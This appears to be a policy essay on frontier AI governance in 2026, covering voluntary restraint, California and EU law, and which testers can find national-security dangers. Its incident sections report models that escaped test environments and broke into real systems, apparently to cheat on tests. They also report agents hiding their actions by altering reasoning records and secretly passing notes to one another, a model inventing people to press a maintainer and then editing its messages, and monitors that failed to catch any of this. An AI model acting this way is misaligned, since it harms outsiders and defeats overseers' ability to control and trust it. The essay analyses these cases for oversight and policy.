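*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

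Later that month Amodei disclosed the six-week delay to the company's next training run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not reacting to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic had also paused some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had restricted its own staff's use of one model.

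Anthropic stopped promising to pause but still held models back, and OpenAI stopped a large training run in August. These delays suggest that some voluntary restraint is possible under competition. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares even rose on the news. This is weak evidence because it covers only one day's trading, and investors may have seen the delay as a sign of how powerful the model would be.

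Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made similar allowances for competition a year earlier. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided it announces the change and remains more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

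### Practices that have lasted

Companies have been more consistent about publishing information. OpenAI and Anthropic still issue long system cards, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways the company's assessment could be wrong, including that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Anthropic also grades itself against published goals. One was to build an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company judged in October that it had met this goal, almost three months early.

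Some developers have published information that embarrassed them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These disclosures are better evidence of a safety norm than system cards are, because system cards also help to sell the model. But the victims might have revealed some of these incidents anyway, and nobody outside the companies knows how many others there were.

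Competition seems to have most weakened the safety practices that delay a release, such as pausing or giving outside testers several weeks with a model. Some testers say they no longer get that much time. Publishing a report, by contrast, need not delay a release. The practices that cause delay are also the ones that would give a government time to prepare.

Outside access is improving in one respect. Johnson reports that Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture working inside the company, with access to its models similar to an employee's. If other developers copy this, it would be an example of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in recruitment. According to Amodei, many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks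 them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies then "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the early spread of safety frameworks is consistent with it. Recruitment pressure should work best for practices that recruits can see and that companies would rather adopt than lose recruits.

The newest voluntary norms are in the White House accord of 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that frontier developers should monitor their models' dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and report to a committee of the board. The 2023 commitments included outside red teaming but not an auditor of the company's controls. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI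 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

### Evidence from insiders

Many people who work at these companies doubt that voluntary restraint is enough. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and more signed later. The signatories know their companies from the inside, but they chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. Signing a letter also takes much less commitment than resigning.

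Their employers' leaders have admitted much the same. Semafor reports that by February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Critics such as Sacks see self-interest in these appeals. Employees often own shares and could gain from rules that kept out competitors, but that poorly explains why they would ask to slow down their own work. Executives have a more obvious motive, since saying that only government can solve the problem excuses them from solving it. Both explanations could be partly true, and neither suggests that companies find restraint easy.

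In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

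Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the investigation found. A developer has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. But outside testing depends on staff who will tell evaluators where to look. If staff are unsure which conversations could get them fired, they will probably say less, whatever OpenAI intended.

### Laws that support the norms

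California and the European Union have turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer must follow the framework it writes for itself. It must also review the framework every year and cover models that only its own staff use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

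SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore a promise but leaves the company free to weaken it. A company may also make its more ambitious promises outside the documents the law covers. Anthropic meets the legal requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state may not be able to enforce everything in Anthropic's better-known policy. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so a fine of that size would hardly affect a decision about a six-week delay. Bad publicity from a court case might matter more.

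SB 53's other weakness is verification. An earlier draft included third-party assessments, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law does not require them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that without independent checks the state may catch only fairly egregious violations. ARI wants stricter rules, but its point is sound, because an official who reads a company's account of its own tests will have trouble telling whether the tests were any good.

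The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, returned to the law in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) support the law's approach, which they trace to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence, because companies know the most about the technology. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues think this will produce evidence for better laws later. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

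Singer and colleagues consider the checking unfinished, however. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports need urgent attention. They also want the state to develop more capacity to evaluate models, and to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

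California's legislature has passed another bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives an example of why certification might help. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

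The EU's AI Act is stricter. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can sign a code of practice that includes a safety framework, or show in some other way that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to reduce serious risks is in the Act, so a developer cannot remove it by rewriting its framework.

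## Who can find the dangers that matter to national security

A law can require a company to test its models, but testing does little good if the tester misses the danger or finds it too late. In 2026 several AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and other models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. These cases give some idea of what companies, independent evaluators and governments can each find, how soon they find it and whom they tell.

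### Dangers that arise before release

METR objects to relying on pre-deployment testing partly because a company cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, whereas it can withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous or cut off access for employees who misuse one. A thief could take the weights at any time after training, even if nobody ever uses the model. METR therefore compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone puts them to use.

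METR recommends that developers test models earlier, at the latest before most of their staff start using them. In its view, developers should also forecast what their next model will be able to do, so that they don't train one they cannot handle safely. They should secure their model weights before they build anything more powerful, and monitor what their staff and AI agents do with unreleased models. METR also wants them to publish their rules for these decisions, disclose dangerous capabilities even in models the public can't use, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. It accepts that some disclosures may have to wait, as those of serious software flaws do.

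Theft is the part of this argument with the least public evidence. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that the newest models spend months inside a company before release, which is when a rival country would most want to steal them. It gives two examples of poor security. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. As far as the public knows, neither case involved stolen weights. The second suggests that a government with access to models can leak that access too.

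There is more evidence about how companies use their own models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside the companies have often had little safety testing and run without important safeguards. Chan also suspected that the companies' published tests do not reflect how they use the models themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further in a post that Axios quoted: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

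Testers switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, but then only the test environment and the model's training stop it from accessing other people's computers.

Companies have started to check models before using them widely. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The review is roughly what METR asked for, but a day is short. In one of the incidents Anthropic later disclosed, the model worked for about 34 hours, so even one test of that length would not have fitted into the review.

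Government testers do some of this work too. UK AISI simulates a company using a model for safety research and checks whether the model tries to sabotage the research. It ran these tests on unreleased versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It also red-teams the systems that companies use to monitor their internal models. UK AISI depends on invitations from the companies for all of this work.

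### Models that attacked real organisations during tests

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Gioino reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months and had also breached a second company. According to Manning, the agents tried to hide what they had done by changing the records of their reasoning. Chan said the AI tools investigators used to review those records were "super, super unreliable". In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again.

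OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It had found three incidents by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. In each case, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

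| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs, and reached a database of real records | Recognised that the company was real, but carried on |
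| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's login details to get further into its systems | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, and the oldest incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

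Finding these incidents required searching a very large number of records, which no outside evaluator could have done without Anthropic's files. The company first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. It missed the fourth incident because the review left out some of the runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. However, the search relied on an AI model to judge other AI models, and Chan's complaint about investigators' tools suggests treating that finding with some caution.

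Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew much of this in September, after its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it keep working on the task.

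Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake. The filters on the public version of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, so customers were better protected from this behaviour than outsiders were during the company's own tests.

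Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic have also had such problems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also cites an incident during an outside organisation's cyber test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and one in which a Google model got into three outside systems without permission.

Incidents at four of the leading developers make it hard to argue that companies can be trusted to contain their models without outside checks. The incidents also reflect poorly on independent evaluators. One private partner, Irregular, built all the tests in which Claude attacked real organisations, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the open connection.

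The companies did better at disclosure. Anthropic looked for incidents that no victim had reported, told the victims before it told the public, and corrected its first account when further work contradicted it. It has also given METR eight weeks to investigate, with the option of more. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The arrangement was useful before the investigation had properly begun, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting records for METR.

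### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

Between 25 and 28 July, a government test went wrong in a similar way. UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. The models had no cyber filters and had open internet access so that they could download tools.

In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, about one in five of the 43 in which the institute tested it. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on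 the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left.

The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. But the institute admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm. The institute had itself created an externality, because these people had not agreed to take part in a test and did not know there was one.

UK AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own mistakes. Some faulty instructions led the model to treat the task as impossible to finish within the intended limits. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier ones. The institute had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Its security team caught the problem through general network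 monitoring three days after the first unsanctioned action, and shut everything down within an hour.

It informed GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted others affected. It published its account on 4 August. METR is also reviewing this incident.

The dates suggest that testers did not warn one another fast enough. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach four days before UK AISI's first incident, and Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests two days before it. Anthropic's account mentions notices to Irregular and to the victims on 27 July but none to UK AISI, which was still running Mythos 5 with an open connection. An immediate warning to everyone testing the model might have prevented the attack on the software project.

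UK AISI then investigated why the model behaved this way. When a model works on a long task, it periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue with a simulated internet or stopped it and asked about the maintainer.

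With about four of these additions, Mythos 5's output stated in more than half of runs that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16, the model continued in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. A plain prohibition usually worked, so its absence from the original test looks more important. But three failures in 25 is far too many for a model that can reach real systems.

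The experiment also showed that asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would do harm.

Mythos 5 gave strange reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also treated the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason in the models' answers, all of which supported continuing the attack. They suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they lacked the information about the training needed to check this. Anthropic, which had that information, investigated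 the biased reasoning in its own incidents but found no definite cause.

To see how common the problem was, the institute put eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The rate was 1 per cent for Opus 5, below 1 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

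The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is encouraging, but they suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. They may have behaved better only because they recognised the test. Low rates of completed attacks can also mislead because models stop for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

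A government institute can make a comparison like this more easily than a developer, which would need a rival's permission to test the rival's models with their filters off. But UK AISI still depended on the industry, using Anthropic's Opus 5 to simulate the outside world and to classify what the models did. The two organisations also shared their findings, although Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is a separate analysis.

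After July, UK AISI showed that it could look for the same danger without exposing anyone to it. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test, run before Astra's public release, in which every action was simulated. The institute found that Astra attempted these attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

However, the safer method gives less clear evidence. Astra's output correctly described the results it was given as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so nobody can be sure it would have behaved the same way on the real internet. The July test used the real internet, which made the evidence clearer but the test dangerous. Evaluators will probably need some realistic tests, with strict limits on which outside systems a model can reach and someone watching who can stop it. UK AISI is now building such controls.

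### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Governments care about it more than most companies do because they rely on it to protect their own secrets and try to break it to read those of other countries. In 2026, private researchers using AI models made important cryptographic discoveries before any government announced them.

The first concerned HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or piece of software comes from the right source. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about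 $100,000.

If breaking a scheme should take about 2^128 steps, halving its key strength reduces that to about 2^64, or about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody was using HAWK yet, so Anthropic could publish the attack without endangering anyone.

The second discovery was more serious because it affects cryptography already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to those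 standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The government issued its own warnings on 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes two of them. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have not named the algorithms and will not publish their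 methods. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how bad the weaknesses are.

Private expertise was decisive in both cases. The US government could easily have afforded $100,000 for the work on HAWK, but it lacked the unreleased models needed for the December discoveries, and perhaps people who knew how to get the most out of them. The NSA may already have known of the weaknesses and kept them secret, but there is no public sign of this. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

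Commercial motives may have helped, since the companies depend on secure networks themselves and a model that makes mathematical discoveries is good publicity. The companies also wrote that they test models' cryptographic abilities because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act".

On the public evidence, the US government learned about the December weaknesses because two American companies chose to tell it. Executive Order 14409 would not have guaranteed this, because it leaves developers to decide whether to submit a model. Britain, in turn, depended on the United States. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could soon do the same. A foreign laboratory might tell only its own government, or nobody.

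Cryptography is unusually well suited to private testing because the algorithms are public and a mathematician can check an attack without handling anything dangerous or secret. By contrast, tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons have sometimes been inconclusive.

### Matching tasks to testers

The 2026 cases strongly support giving developers the first task, finding out what a new model can do. They have the model months before anyone else, and they know how to draw out its abilities. They are less reliable at noticing when their own models misbehave. OpenAI's monitoring missed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found its incidents only after another company's announcement prompted it to look.

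Government should be best at judging how much an ability would help an adversary, but the 2026 incidents hardly tested this. UK AISI did not need secret intelligence to discover what Mythos 5 would do, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not need it to find flaws in cryptography. The best evidence for it is still the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA. For cyberattacks and biology, the case for government rests mainly on argument, though a plausible one. After the December discoveries, for instance, only the government could know which of its most sensitive networks were exposed.

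Outside testers can do much more when they have deep access. UK AISI could run its replays only because it had complete records of the models' reasoning and could switch off their filters. The companies granted all of this access voluntarily, so the cases offer little guidance on how a law should handle a developer that refuses.

The cases also support independent review, though they don't favour one kind of reviewer. Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was too generous to its model, and UK AISI later found the same biased reasoning in its own incident. UK AISI also had an interest in how people saw its mistakes, so it was right to ask METR for a review. But METR, a small organisation whose independence some critics dispute, has now taken on incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. With only one widely used investigator, the field has very little spare capacity for independent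 review, and governments or insurers that want more will have to pay for more organisations to do it.

Government has the strongest case for handling the last task, acting on a danger. An AI company can move its own systems to better cryptography, but it cannot make a power company or a ministry do so. In December the NSA could at least back a warning to the operators of sensitive networks with its authority. There is less evidence that government is good at deciding when to stop a model, since the June shutdown showed only that it could stop one.

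Officials also have to hear about a danger before they can act. California and the EU require developers to report serious safety incidents, but a model that finds a flaw in a public algorithm during an ordinary test has probably not caused an incident. A duty to report discoveries like those made in December would cover such cases, and it would add little burden for companies that already report them voluntarily.
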